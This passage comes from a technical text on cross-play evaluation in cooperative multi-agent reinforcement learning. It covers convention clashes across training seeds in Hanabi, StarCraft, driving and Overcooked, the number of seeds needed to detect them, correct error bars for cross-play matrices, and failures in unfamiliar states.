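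The same paper gives some evidence that the architectures mattered. An agent from the earlier public release of SAD scored 23.99 in self-play and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed. The comparison is imperfect because Hu and colleagues picked that agent for its cross-play score and changed the training set-up for their own pool. Still, the two results are so far apart that it would be a mistake to put the whole drop to 2.52 down to the seed.

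One incompatible agent can also lower a pool's average. Hu and colleagues trained another twelve SAD agents with an extra task, predicting whether a card could be played or discarded, and these averaged 17.65 in cross-play. Without the worst agent, the average rose to 21.09, which implies that this agent averaged only about half a point with the other eleven. Leaving out the worst of the ordinary SAD agents raised their average only to 3.02, so poor coordination was widespread in that pool.

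Forkel and colleagues' Hanabi teams provide cleaner evidence because the runs differed only in seed. The teams trained with independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent learns independently, and a weak entropy bonus (a coefficient of 0.01). By Lanctot and colleagues' measure, the scores in the previous section amount to losses of 37% with two players, 86% with three and nearly 99% with four or five. A higher coefficient removed most of the gap, so the result applies to IPPO with this setting, not to IPPO in general.

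The two-player average of 15.45 has a reported standard error of 1.89, which implies a standard deviation of about 6.5 points across the twelve mixed pairings. Some pairs must therefore have coordinated much better than others, as in the invented matrix.

The small number of seeds matters more with larger teams. Forkel and colleagues trained four seeds for the four-player game, so every mixed team contained one agent from each of the same four runs. The 24 possible teams differed only in which agent played in which position. The five-player score also comes from rearranging a single set of five runs. Neither score can be used to estimate how much the results might vary with another set of runs.

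### Matched and mismatched seeds in StarCraft

Hanabi players must interpret each other's hints, so the game is unusually vulnerable to clashing conventions. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) tested whether conventions also clash in tasks that depend on movement and timing. They trained teams with IPPO and four other common learning methods, then compared teams from a single run with teams that mixed agents from two runs of the same method.

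One task came from a set of simple simulations in which the agents are particles moving on a plane. Three predators chased a prey that had already learned to escape, and they scored a point for each step when at least two of them touched it. The other four tasks were battles in the video game StarCraft II. In three, a squad of marines faced an enemy squad with one more marine, and in the fourth, three units of one kind fought five of another.

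The researchers scored mixed teams by trying every split of agents between two runs. A team of five marines, for example, might have one member from the first run and four from the second, or two and three. They ran 128 episodes for each split and averaged the scores over all splits. Overall, teams from a single run scored higher than mixed teams.

These results do not establish how common the effect is, because Wang and colleagues chose tasks that showed it. They needed teammates with varied habits to test a new training method, so they dropped tasks where the difference was not significant, including three StarCraft battles and a particle task called Spread.

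The battles they dropped included eight marines against eight enemies, but they kept eight marines against nine. Perhaps an outnumbered squad has to coordinate its movements and targets more closely, which would make its agents' habits more likely to clash. That would fit the results from Lanctot and colleagues' games, where the partner's training run mattered only if the task required agents to take account of each other.

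### Driving agents that agree across seeds

Some agents that learn by self-play do just as well with partners from other runs. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes NOMAD, a system that adapts a driving policy to an unfamiliar city. The policy first learns to imitate human drivers in one city, such as Boston. It then practises by self-play in a simulator based on the map of another city, such as Singapore, where it controls all the moving cars. Each car earns a reward for reaching its goal and a penalty for colliding or leaving the road.

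The researchers suspected that separate runs might develop incompatible driving habits, so they trained five seeds and tested all 25 pairings. They did this for three pairs of cities and 48 saved versions of the policy from different stages of training. In one late version for Singapore, cars reached their goals 94.3% of the time in both self-play and cross-play. Across all 48 versions, the two success rates never differed by more than about half a percentage point. Scores for how humanlike the driving was also matched.

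Wang and colleagues credit the imitation policy from which all five runs started and the penalty that discouraged them from moving far from it. Because the runs shared this starting point, random initial weights could not push the driving policies towards different conventions. The imitation policy also contained habits that human drivers already share.

The map also specifies the direction of traffic, so agents from different runs don't disagree about which side of the road to drive on. The choice is arbitrary in principle, but it was the same for every run that trained for Singapore.

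The task may also have given agents trained with different seeds few opportunities to learn incompatible behavior. Each scene lasted nine seconds, and much of what a car had to do, such as staying on the road and reaching its goal in time, depended little on the other drivers. The success rates alone are not enough to distinguish this explanation from the one Wang and colleagues give. However, the cars reached their goals less often when the researchers replaced the surrounding traffic with recordings of human drivers, which could not react to them.

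## How many seeds are needed

Wang and colleagues' driving agents coordinated well with partners from all five seeds, but five runs can learn the same convention by chance, and tests on them would then miss an incompatible one that other seeds produce. When the runs do differ, the average cross-play score from such a small sample depends heavily on which runs the researchers happened to train, and the usual error bars can be far too narrow to reflect this.

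### Missing a rival convention

Suppose that runs settle on conventions independently of one another, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The chance that all S runs settle on the same one is

p₁^S + p₂^S + p₃^S + …

If two conventions are equally likely, the chance that all runs learn the same one is 1/16 with five runs and 1/512 with ten. More conventions make an accidental match rarer, as long as they are about equally likely. With Hanabi's 120 possible colour codes, two runs would almost always be enough to expose the problem.

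Seed dependence is much harder to detect when one convention is common and its rival is rare. If 90% of runs learn the common one, five runs will all agree about 59% of the time, and thirty runs will still all agree about 4% of the time.

| Runs | All agree, if conventions split 50/50 | All agree, if they split 90/10 | Largest plausible share of a rival that no run has shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.3% | 59% | 43% |
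| 10 | 0.2% | 35% | 28% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 12% | 16% |
| 30 | under 0.001% | 4% | 11% |
| 50 | under 0.001% | 0.5% | 7% |

The last column uses the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the range of probabilities that fit an observed count. If an outcome appears in none of S runs, the top of the 95% interval is about 3.84/(S + 3.84). *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) applies the formula to 50 training seeds. An outcome that never appeared in those 50 runs could still have a probability of up to 7.1%.

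A rival convention learned by 10% of runs would cause clashes in more than 10% of pairings, because only one partner needs to use it. Among new runs, the two conventions would meet in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairings.

The same arithmetic applies to runs that simply learn badly. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained deep Q-learning agents on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task where about 5% of runs end with very low scores. A set of ten runs has about a 60% chance of including none of these failures. On this task, they needed roughly 20 runs to see how much performance varied and 30 to estimate the average accurately.

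Playing more games with the same agents does not make up for having too few seeds. The evaluation in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* used six seeds and 1,024 games for each pairing. That many games measures each pairing well, but a convention that arises in 10% of training runs would still be absent from all six runs 53% of the time.

The number of seeds an engineer needs therefore depends on the claim. Two runs are enough to show that a training method can produce incompatible agents, if the agents are competent but reliably fail when paired across runs. No number of compatible runs can prove that the method never produces incompatible agents, and each additional one only lowers how common an unseen, incompatible convention could be.

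### Fifty-six scores from eight runs

Eight runs of a two-player game fill 56 off-diagonal cells of the cross-play matrix. The usual way to put an error bar on their average treats the cells as 56 separate measurements. Forkel and colleagues call the resulting formulas naive. For two players and S runs, with μ̂ as the cross-play score, they are

σ̂² = 1/(S(S − 1) − 1) × (sum of (Mᵢⱼ − μ̂)² over all i ≠ j)

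standard error = σ̂/√(S(S − 1))

The average μ̂ is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repeats of the whole experiment. The standard error is wrong because the entries are not independent, since each run affects every score in its row and column.

Forkel and colleagues propose using each run only once. Researchers train 2K runs and divide them into K separate pairs. If Xₖ is the cross-play score of pair k, averaged over both orders of play, then

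μ̂ = 1/K × (sum of Xₖ)

σ̂² = 1/(K − 1) × (sum of (Xₖ − μ̂)²)

standard error = σ̂/√K

With n players, the method needs K separate groups of n runs, and Xₖ averages over every way of assigning group k's runs to the n positions. The formulas leave out the error from playing a finite number of games, which is small because simulating games takes little compute.

An invented example shows how much the choice of formula can matter. Suppose each run is bad with probability 0.1, and a pair scores 10 if both of its runs are good and 0 otherwise. Both runs are good with probability 0.81, so the true average is 8.1. The variance of a single score is 100 × 0.81 × 0.19 = 15.39, so the standard deviation is 3.92. With eight runs, treating the 56 entries as independent gives a standard error of 3.92/√56 = 0.52.

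The correct calculation has to include the covariance between pairings that share a run. Two such pairings involve three runs, all of which are good with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the covariance is 100 × (0.729 − 0.81²) = 7.29. The order of play makes no difference here, which leaves 28 distinct pairings, and each of them shares a run with 12 others. The variance of the average is therefore

(15.39 + 12 × 7.29)/28 = 3.67

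and the standard error is 1.92, nearly four times the naive value. To bring the real error down to 0.52, researchers would need more than a hundred runs.

Four separate pairs give a standard error of 3.92/√4 = 1.96. Discarding 24 of the 28 pairings loses almost no precision in this example, because a bad run fails with every partner and one pairing usually reveals it. Even with a correct standard error, the average is very uncertain. With only four values, the usual 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors in each direction, or about 6.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

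Separate pairs waste more information when the variation comes from clashing conventions. Suppose instead that every run is competent and follows one of two equally likely conventions, with a score of 10 for a match and 0 for a clash. Knowing that runs 1 and 2 clash doesn't help predict whether runs 1 and 3 will, so every distinct pairing adds information. The average over all 28 pairings has a standard error of 0.94, compared with 2.5 for four separate pairs. The naive formula gives 0.67, which is too small only because it counts each pairing twice, once for each order of play.

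These two cases are close to the extremes. If the order of the agents in a pair makes no difference, the true standard error of the all-pairs average is between √2 and √(2(S − 1)) times the naive one. Forkel and colleagues used the naive formula for their Hanabi results, partly to match earlier papers. They reported a standard error of 1.89 for the weak-entropy two-player score. If the observed spread among the entries is accurate, the true standard error is between about 2.7 and 4.6. The nine-point gap from self-play is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

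Wolski and colleagues used separate pairs, with eight seeds for each version of their program. They warn that under the all-pairs method, a few weak seeds would appear in a disproportionate number of pairings. If three of the eight seeds are weak, 18 of the 28 pairings include at least one of them, but on average so does the same share of randomly chosen separate pairs. Using separate pairs therefore corrects the error bar but doesn't change the expected average.

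### Resampling whole runs

Researchers can keep all the pairings and still get a reasonable error bar by resampling runs instead of scores. The bootstrap draws S runs at random from the original S, allowing repeats, and builds a new matrix from the scores between them. A bad run's failures therefore enter or leave the matrix together, and they count twice if the run is drawn twice. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the matrix averages forms the interval.

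When a bootstrap draw includes the same run twice, the cell that pairs the run with itself needs a value. The diagonal entry would be wrong because it is a self-play score. *Network Data* (2019) describes a solution by Snijders and Borgatti, who fill such cells with random picks from the off-diagonal scores. With eight runs, about one cell in eight is filled this way. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) analyses a similar bootstrap for tests that compare pairs of people's images, and proves that it overestimates the variance in small samples. Its intervals can therefore be too wide, which is a safer mistake than the one the naive formula makes.

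The accuracy of a bootstrap interval depends heavily on what is resampled. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) tested several versions of the bootstrap on simulated results for agents that operate computer programs. Resampling only the repeated attempts at each task produced nominal 95% intervals that contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling every level, including the scenarios and their settings, raised this to 95%. Resampling cross-play games but not training runs would be the same kind of mistake.

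The jackknife is a simpler alternative that leaves out one run at a time. If μ̂₋ᵢ is the average without run i, then

standard error² = (S − 1)/S × (sum of (μ̂₋ᵢ − μ̂)² over all runs)

Hu and colleagues published enough results to apply the jackknife to one of their Hanabi pools, which contains twelve SAD agents trained with the card-prediction task. Leaving out the worst agent changed the cross-play average by 3.44 points, five times the reported error of 0.69. The jackknife standard error must therefore be at least 3.44, regardless of how much leaving out each of the other eleven agents would change the average.

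No resampling method works well with very few runs. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), on training language-model agents, resamples whole seeds but had only three, and it warns that its intervals are only approximate. Three runs allow just ten different resamples, ignoring order. The problem is worse for a cross-play matrix, because each resample has a one-in-nine chance of picking the same run three times and so containing no pairing of different runs.

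Resampling also cannot reproduce a failure that is absent from the original runs. In the example with bad runs, all eight runs are good 43% of the time. Every entry is then 10, so the naive formula, separate pairs, the bootstrap and the jackknife all give an error of zero. *Inference with Dyadic Data* (2015), which studies statistics for data on pairs, warns that the usual normal approximation can be very poor with few units. It considers roughly 150 units enough for most datasets when suitable corrections are used. Few cross-play experiments have close to that many.

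### Scores with several peaks

The average can also be a score that hardly any pairing gets, as in the four-run matrix with two conventions. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores tend to form several clusters, and they therefore argue for training enough seeds to capture all of them. The same problem occurs with single agents. When Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 deep Q-learning agents to drive an underpowered car up a hill, the average return was about −425, but most agents scored around −450 and a smaller group around −250.

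Researchers should therefore publish the whole matrix, or at least the distribution of its entries. Patterson and colleagues also recommend tolerance intervals, which estimate the range that contains, say, 90% of all runs. As researchers add runs, a confidence interval for the average shrinks, whereas a tolerance interval converges to the actual spread. Someone about to pair two new agents probably cares more about that spread than the exact average.

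Trimmed averages can hide an incompatible run. The interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, has become popular in reinforcement learning because a few extreme results cannot distort it. But if one of eight runs is incompatible with all the others, it accounts for 14 of the 56 entries, which is exactly the lowest quarter that the interquartile mean discards. In the example with bad runs, the ordinary average would then be 7.5 and the interquartile mean a perfect 10.

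### Leaving out weak runs

Researchers can reasonably exclude runs that never learned the task, since they can learn little about conventions from those runs' scores. Wolski and colleagues discarded every version of their program whose average self-play score was below 5. A rule like this does not use cross-play scores, so researchers can set it before they compute the cross-play matrix. They should also report how many runs it removed, since the remaining average describes only competent runs.

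Removing the run with the worst cross-play score is different because it selects on the result the experiment is meant to measure. Hu and colleagues removed such a run but reported the averages with and without it. Reporting only the higher average would have hidden the incompatible agent.

Patterson and colleagues compare dropping failed runs with experiments on rats, where researchers often exclude animals that perform badly. Biologists can justify this because they have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable way to show that a failed run is an anomaly. In Patterson and colleagues' experiments, some agents learned to jump off a cliff at once in every episode, and dropping those runs would have hidden a real weakness of the training method.

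### Fresh seeds after choosing settings

Researchers usually try several values of training settings, such as the entropy coefficient, and keep the one that scores best. On average, that score is too high, because the setting may have scored best partly through lucky seeds. Suppose ten settings are equally good and each measured average has a standard error of 1 point. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. This overestimate grows when researchers try more settings or use fewer seeds for each.

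The standard remedy is to choose the setting with one group of seeds and measure its performance with another. Forkel and colleagues compared entropy coefficients for two-player Hanabi and found that 0.05 gave the best cross-play scores for their main network. They then trained four new runs at that value and reported those runs' scores, explicitly to avoid selection bias.

Fresh seeds give an unbiased score for the chosen setting, but they do not show that it was the best choice. Patterson and colleagues point out that a narrow error bar from these seeds does not account for mistakes made while choosing. They suggest repeating the entire procedure, including the search, with new seeds each time, and reporting how much the final result varies. This is rarely practical for a game that takes as much compute as Hanabi.

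### Common practice and its cost

Reporting standards in the field mostly concern teams that trained together. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, surveyed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning. About a third gave no measure of uncertainty, and the number of training runs ranged from 3 to 100 with no clear standard. They proposed these defaults:

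- ten independent training runs
- 32 test episodes after every 10,000 steps of training, and 320 for the best joint policy found
- 95% confidence intervals for each task
- the interquartile mean, with bootstrap intervals, for combining results across tasks

Ten runs would be a clear improvement for many papers. Pairing agents across them would nearly always reveal two equally common conventions, but about a third of the time it would miss a convention that only 10% of runs learn. The recommended statistics also need changing for cross-play, because each cross-play score comes from two training runs, and Gorsane and colleagues designed their bootstrap for scores that come from one.

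Later advice is stricter. Patterson and colleagues conclude that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few if the results are heavily skewed. *CRAX* (2026), a set of fast simulated tasks for training agents under safety constraints, gives some idea of how much additional seeds help. The typical 95% interval extended about 90% of the average score in each direction with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and further seeds narrowed it only slightly. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because some runs never learned a useful policy. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first few runs happened to agree.

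Recent papers still use few training seeds. *StarCraft+* (2025), a benchmark for teams fighting battles in StarCraft, reports five runs for each case, following an older protocol. *TANDEM* (2026) compares multi-agent training methods with a single training seed for each. It deliberately used its limited compute to vary the simulated worlds, with about 12,000 for training and another 100 for testing. The paper states that its comparisons hold only for that one draw of initial weights and sampled actions. Because random seeds also generate the worlds, a study can report thousands of "seeds" even if it trained each method only once.

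The reason is mostly computing time. On one L40S graphics processor, Forkel and colleagues needed more than 40 hours for each two-player Hanabi run, and more than 60, 80 and 100 hours for three, four and five players. Off-belief learning, a specialised method that trains agents in successive levels, took more than 240 hours per run for two or three players. Thirty ordinary two-player runs would occupy one processor for more than 50 days, and thirty runs of off-belief learning for more than 300. Using separate groups adds even more time for larger teams. Four independent five-player groups need 20 runs and more than 2,000 hours, compared with more than 500 hours for the five runs that Forkel and colleagues trained.

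Researchers can train more seeds in smaller games. Wolski and colleagues needed at most nine hours per run for Yōkai. When Forkel and colleagues compared entropy coefficients, they trained 48 runs per value in Overcooked, 16 in Yōkai and four in Hanabi, which has the most elaborate conventions of the three.

An engineer with a limited budget can train in stages. Four or five runs will usually reveal two conventions if both are common. If competent agents from these runs fail to coordinate with each other, there is little reason to train 25 more just to confirm the problem. If they all coordinate, more runs are worthwhile because a larger sample may reveal a rarer, incompatible convention. Stopping at the first failure biases the average cross-play score downwards, so an engineer who also wants an accurate score should set the number of runs in advance.

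## Why closely coupled agents fail in unfamiliar situations

Competent agents from different runs may fail together because they use incompatible codes. They may also fail without any conflicting habits, because the new partnership leads them into situations that neither met in training.

Gessler and colleagues saw something like this when they tried the Overcooked agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online for people to play with. In Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, both cooks can reach everything they need to make soup. But when a human player left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up an onion and putting it down again. The plates were harmless and the agents had learned to do every remaining step, but they had probably never encountered a kitchen in that state.

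### The partner as part of the environment

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, point out that an agent can treat a partner with a fixed policy as part of the environment. In a game where both players see the whole state, the first player faces these transition probabilities:

P₁(s′ | s, a¹) = sum over a² of π²(a² | s) × P(s′ | s, a¹, a²)

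Here P describes the rules of the game and π² is the partner's policy. Self-play produces a first player that does well under one particular P₁. A new partner changes π², while a slower cooking pot would change P. Either way, P₁ changes, and actions that used to have predictable results start to have different ones. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of a new partner similarly: the pair produces a different distribution of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) from the one that training optimised.

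Early in training, both agents act almost at random and reach a wide range of states, but they visit fewer as they settle into a routine. PPO learns only from recent play, so the states they stop visiting drop out of its data, and later updates can overwrite what the network learned about them. Knott and colleagues suspect that an agent has no incentive to explore further once it has found a good strategy.

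Standard Overcooked makes a narrow routine especially easy to learn because the cooks always start in the same places and nothing in the kitchen happens by chance. Gessler and colleagues note that a fixed sequence of actions for each agent can be optimal in such a game. In principle, two cooks could get a perfect score without observing each other.

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) mapped where agents spent their time in Counter Circuit, a kitchen with a path around a central counter. In one self-play run, the agents moved clockwise and the one at the top did more of the work. In another, they moved counterclockwise and the one at the bottom did more. Both pairs kept to a fixed route and seemed to use at most one of the two pots. Agents from the two runs struggled to work together.

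A stranger who moves one step late, or takes another path to the onions, may not cause trouble at once. But an Overcooked game has hundreds of steps. If each step has a chance ε of taking an agent out of familiar states, the chance of this happening at least once in T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. For a game of 200 steps:

| Chance of leaving familiar states at each step | Chance of leaving them at least once | Average steps in familiar states, if the agent never recovers |
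|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | 198 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 181 |
| 1% | 87% | 86 |
| 5% | over 99.9% | 19 |

Suppose an agent leaves familiar states once in 10,000 steps with its own partner and once in 100 with a stranger. The lower rate would hardly affect its self-play score, but with a stranger it would lose more than half of the average game.

The loss is much smaller if the agent can return to familiar states. If it leaves them with probability ε at each step and returns with probability r, it spends a long-run share ε/(ε + r) of its time in unfamiliar states. With ε at 1% and r at 10%, this share is about 9%. The calculation treats every state as either familiar or unfamiliar, although a network can often cope with small differences, but it explains why a partner with slightly different timing can ruin a whole game.

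### The button game

Gessler and colleagues isolated the problem in a variant of the cat/dog game. Alice now presses one of N buttons, numbered from 0, which lights one of 2N bulbs that Bob can see. If she presses button a, bulb 2a lights up for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. Bob then guesses the pet for the same reward of +10 or −10 as before.

Alice can't control whether the number is even or odd, because the rules of the game tie that to the pet. Bob can be right every time by guessing "cat" for even numbers and "dog" for odd ones, without any agreement with Alice.

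The researchers trained ten pairs of agents by self-play, using a simple form of Q-learning. The agents succeeded with their own partners but failed with partners from other runs, because each Bob had learned about the bulbs his own Alice lit rather than the general rule.

Suppose there are ten buttons and Alice always presses number 3, so Bob sees only bulbs 6 and 7 during training. An Alice from another run who always presses number 8 lights bulb 16 or 17, and Bob's training gives him no reliable answer for either. If he guesses at random whenever a bulb is unfamiliar, and the new Alice is equally likely to prefer any button, their expected score is 1/10 × 10 + 9/10 × 0 = 1.

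Gessler and colleagues also trained a Bob whose Alice pressed buttons at random. He saw all the bulbs, learned the right guess for each, and got a perfect score with every Alice from the ten self-play runs.

Alice's preference for one button is arbitrary and depends on the seed, but it isn't a convention, because Bob can succeed without sharing it if he has enough experience. The same training would not help Bob in the original cat/dog game. If Alice switched the light on and off at random, he would learn only that the light means nothing, and he still couldn't tell which code a new Alice was using.

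### Starting games in the middle

To find out how much of the cross-play gap in Overcooked has the same cause, Gessler and colleagues gave agents experience of the situations that strangers create, without letting them practise with strangers. They trained ten agents on each of five standard kitchens by ordinary self-play, and another ten as follows:

1. Pair the ten policies in every combination and let each pair play some games.
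2. Save every tenth state from those games in a common store.
3. Train each policy by self-play, starting each game from a random state in the store.
4. Empty the store and start again, for ten rounds in total.

Both groups trained for the same number of steps. Each pairing then played 500 test games:

| Kitchen | Ordinary starts: self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Mixed starts: self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
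|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

(The gap of 8 reflects rounding.)

The new starting states removed 87% of the gap in Forced Coordination, where a barrier separates the cooks, and 58% in Counter Circuit. Some mixed pairs in these kitchens had failed completely with ordinary starting states, but none did with the new ones.

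In Coordination Ring, where the cooks share a path around a central counter, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores shrank by only 40%, even though cross-play scores more than doubled. The gap stayed wide because self-play scores also rose, as some pairs discovered faster routines worth about 300 points. Part of the remaining gap may come from pairing a fast cook with a slower one.

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap in Overcooked comes mostly from poor state coverage. The evidence is strong in Forced Coordination and reasonably good in Counter Circuit. It is less clear in Coordination Ring, because the experiment can't show whether the remaining 71 points of the gap come from states the agents still hadn't seen enough of, from uneven skill, or from real disagreements, such as which way to go round.

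The size of the gap also depends on the training program. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, likewise trained ten self-play seeds per kitchen and found gaps of 66 points in Cramped Room, 190 in Forced Coordination and 246 in Coordination Ring. The 2-point gap in Cramped Room for Gessler and colleagues' agents may therefore not hold for other agents.

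### Why this does not teach a shared convention

Gessler and colleagues never trained two different policies together, so their agents could not learn the habits of partners from other runs. An agent might start a game in a position that a counterclockwise pair had created, but it played on from there with its usual partner, and the two could turn round if they preferred to go clockwise.

A saved state also doesn't specify what to do next. The two-action game from earlier has only one state, so the store would contain nothing new, and runs A and B would still settle on opposite actions.

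The ten runs were not fully independent, however, since they all drew starting situations from the same store. This could have made their routines more alike, even without any shared practice. The agents had also trained on states produced by the runs they later met in the test. Pairing them with an eleventh run that had contributed nothing to the store would be a harder test, and would better measure how useful the method is with unfamiliar partners. The experiment doesn't need that test to explain the gap, though.

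### Kitchens with secrets

If unfamiliar states were the whole problem, mixed starts would work in any kitchen. To test this, Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2, in which cooks can see only two squares in each direction and have to prepare a particular recipe. Only one cook can see what the recipe is. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. There are three types of kitchen:

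- In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can pay to press a button that displays the recipe to both.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct.
- In Demo Cook, there is neither, and the informed cook has to show the recipe by starting to make it.

Each type has a simple version and a more complex one. Ten seeds for each method gave these results:

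| Kitchen | Cross-play, ordinary starts | Cross-play, mixed starts | Gap, ordinary starts | Gap, mixed starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 210 | 176 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | 175 | 183 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | 220 | 230 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | 220 | 142 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 138 | 54 |
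| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 140 | 138 |

In the first four kitchens, mixed pairs lost points on average regardless of training method. The gap was smaller in the wide Test-Time kitchen mostly because self-play scores fell from 194 to 137, while cross-play scores rose by only 18. When the researchers watched the games, they saw self-play agents using private signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. Agents from other runs stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish.

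The simple Demo Cook kitchen is the exception. An onion in the pot is good evidence that the recipe contains onions, whichever run the cook comes from. Perhaps agents from different runs already interpreted the onion this way and mainly needed practice in unfamiliar positions. But this explanation should also apply to the wide version, where mixed starts barely helped.

### Unit tests for cooks

New partners are only one source of unfamiliar states. Knott and colleagues had already looked at others in 2021, borrowing an idea from software engineering. Programmers write unit tests, which run a program on awkward inputs and check that it gives the right output. The researchers did the same for Overcooked agents by putting them in situations where the right behaviour was obvious:

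- *Unusual states.* A finished soup sits on a counter, the agent is holding the wrong object, or objects clutter the kitchen.
- *Unusual partners.* The partner blocks the onion supply, or the agent is standing in the partner's way.
- *Partners that only memory can identify.* The partner has stopped moving or acts at random, so the agent has to take over its work.

The researchers created several versions of each situation, because small changes in position could alter what the agents did, and ran 50 trials. None of the agents, which had trained with PPO alongside simulated humans rather than in self-play, scored above 65%. A hand-designed planning program, which chose a task and worked out how to do it, scored 86% in tests of unusual states and 95% in tests with unusual partners.

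Knott and colleagues also started training games from states recorded from two humans playing together, much as Gessler and colleagues later did with states from other runs. This raised scores on tests of both unusual states and unusual partners. But average scores with a set of 20 simulated partners stayed the same or fell, depending on which partners the agents had trained with. Someone looking only at those averages would have concluded that the new starting states were useless or harmful.

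These tests are now old and are useful mainly for their method. An average over ordinary games gives little weight to a rare situation, even if the agent fails in it every time. A unit test can put the agent in that situation directly, but only if someone has thought of it.

### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

All of those agents had trained in one kitchen at a time, and Knott and colleagues suggested that robustness might require more than that. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) had extended research on varied training environments from single agents to groups. Jha and colleagues later asked whether agents that train in many environments also work better with new partners.

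Their method, Cross-environment Cooperation (CEC), is ordinary self-play with a different task m in every game. If S(π, π, m) is the score of a policy playing with a copy of itself, training maximises

J(π) = average of S(π, π, m) over all tasks m

In self-play, a policy trains only with itself. Jha and colleagues first tested this on a small grid where two agents must stand on different green squares. Each step carries a one-point penalty, and each agent gets 3 points for every step that both are in position on those squares. In the standard version, the agents start at equal distances from both squares. Agents in one self-play run may learn "red goes up, blue goes down", and agents in another may learn the reverse.

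CEC agents trained with random starting points and goals, and never on the standard version, but they still scored 0.931 on it with new partners. The maximum is 1, and a perfectly adaptable agent would score 0.955. Agents trained by ordinary self-play did badly with new partners. A fixed rule such as "red goes up" stops working once the goals move, so the agents have to respond to where everything is. One agent is often closer to one of the goals, which gives agents from separate runs the same reason to choose it. The CEC agents also needed memory, and couldn't score above zero without it.

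For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a generator that takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places pots, onions, plates and delivery points at random around them, and sometimes rotates the result. It can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. The researchers excluded the five standard kitchens from CEC's training and trained six seeds of each method for 3 billion steps.

With new partners, CEC agents averaged 130.5 points on the five standard kitchens, more than any of the methods trained in those kitchens. These included fictitious co-play (FCP), which trains an agent with partners from many seeds. The difference was even larger on 100 newly generated kitchens, where FCP scored zero on every one, as did E3T, a method that makes the training partner act partly at random. Training CEC for an extra 100 million steps in a single kitchen improved its cross-play scores there but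 lowered them in new kitchens, so even a broadly trained agent can lose some of its ability to generalize.

In games with 80 people, CEC scored higher than self-play and FCP but lower than E3T, which had been trained in the test kitchens. People still preferred CEC as a partner, and it collided with them less often.

Kang and colleagues later ran CEC's official program with ten seeds, and their results are less flattering:

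| Kitchen | Self-play agents: self-play | Cross-play | CEC: self-play | Cross-play | FCP: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 82 | 52 | 107 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 203 | 175 | 166 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 221 | 219 | 227 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 112 | 81 | 140 |

CEC again beat ordinary self-play in every cross-play comparison, but it earned much less with its own partners, and FCP did better in three of the four kitchens. FCP had the advantage of training in the kitchen where it was tested. Even so, Jha and colleagues' claim that varied environments can do more for coordination than varied partners looks doubtful for a kitchen the agents have already trained in.

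### New partners and new places

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a foraging game in which two agents get a reward if they both go to the same one of two goals. They tested each method with new partners, with the goals in new places, with both changes together, and with neither change.

Every method did well when nothing changed. Self-play and FCP agents failed when the goals moved. CEC agents coped with new goal positions, but their scores dropped when they had a new partner. With new goals and a new partner together, they scored about half as much as agents that had trained with both varied partners and varied goals.

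Agents trained in varied environments evidently still form conventions. "Go to the goal on the left" and "go to the upper goal" both work for almost any arrangement of the goals, so separate runs could learn either, and their agents would clash whenever the goal on the left was the lower one. In Jha and colleagues' grid game, position often settles who should go where. When they added a second pair of goals, which gave agents more to agree about, CEC's score with new partners in the standard version fell to 0.40. Zhang and colleagues also found splits between CEC runs in Overcooked's Coordination Ring, where some agents set off clockwise and others counterclockwise from the same position.

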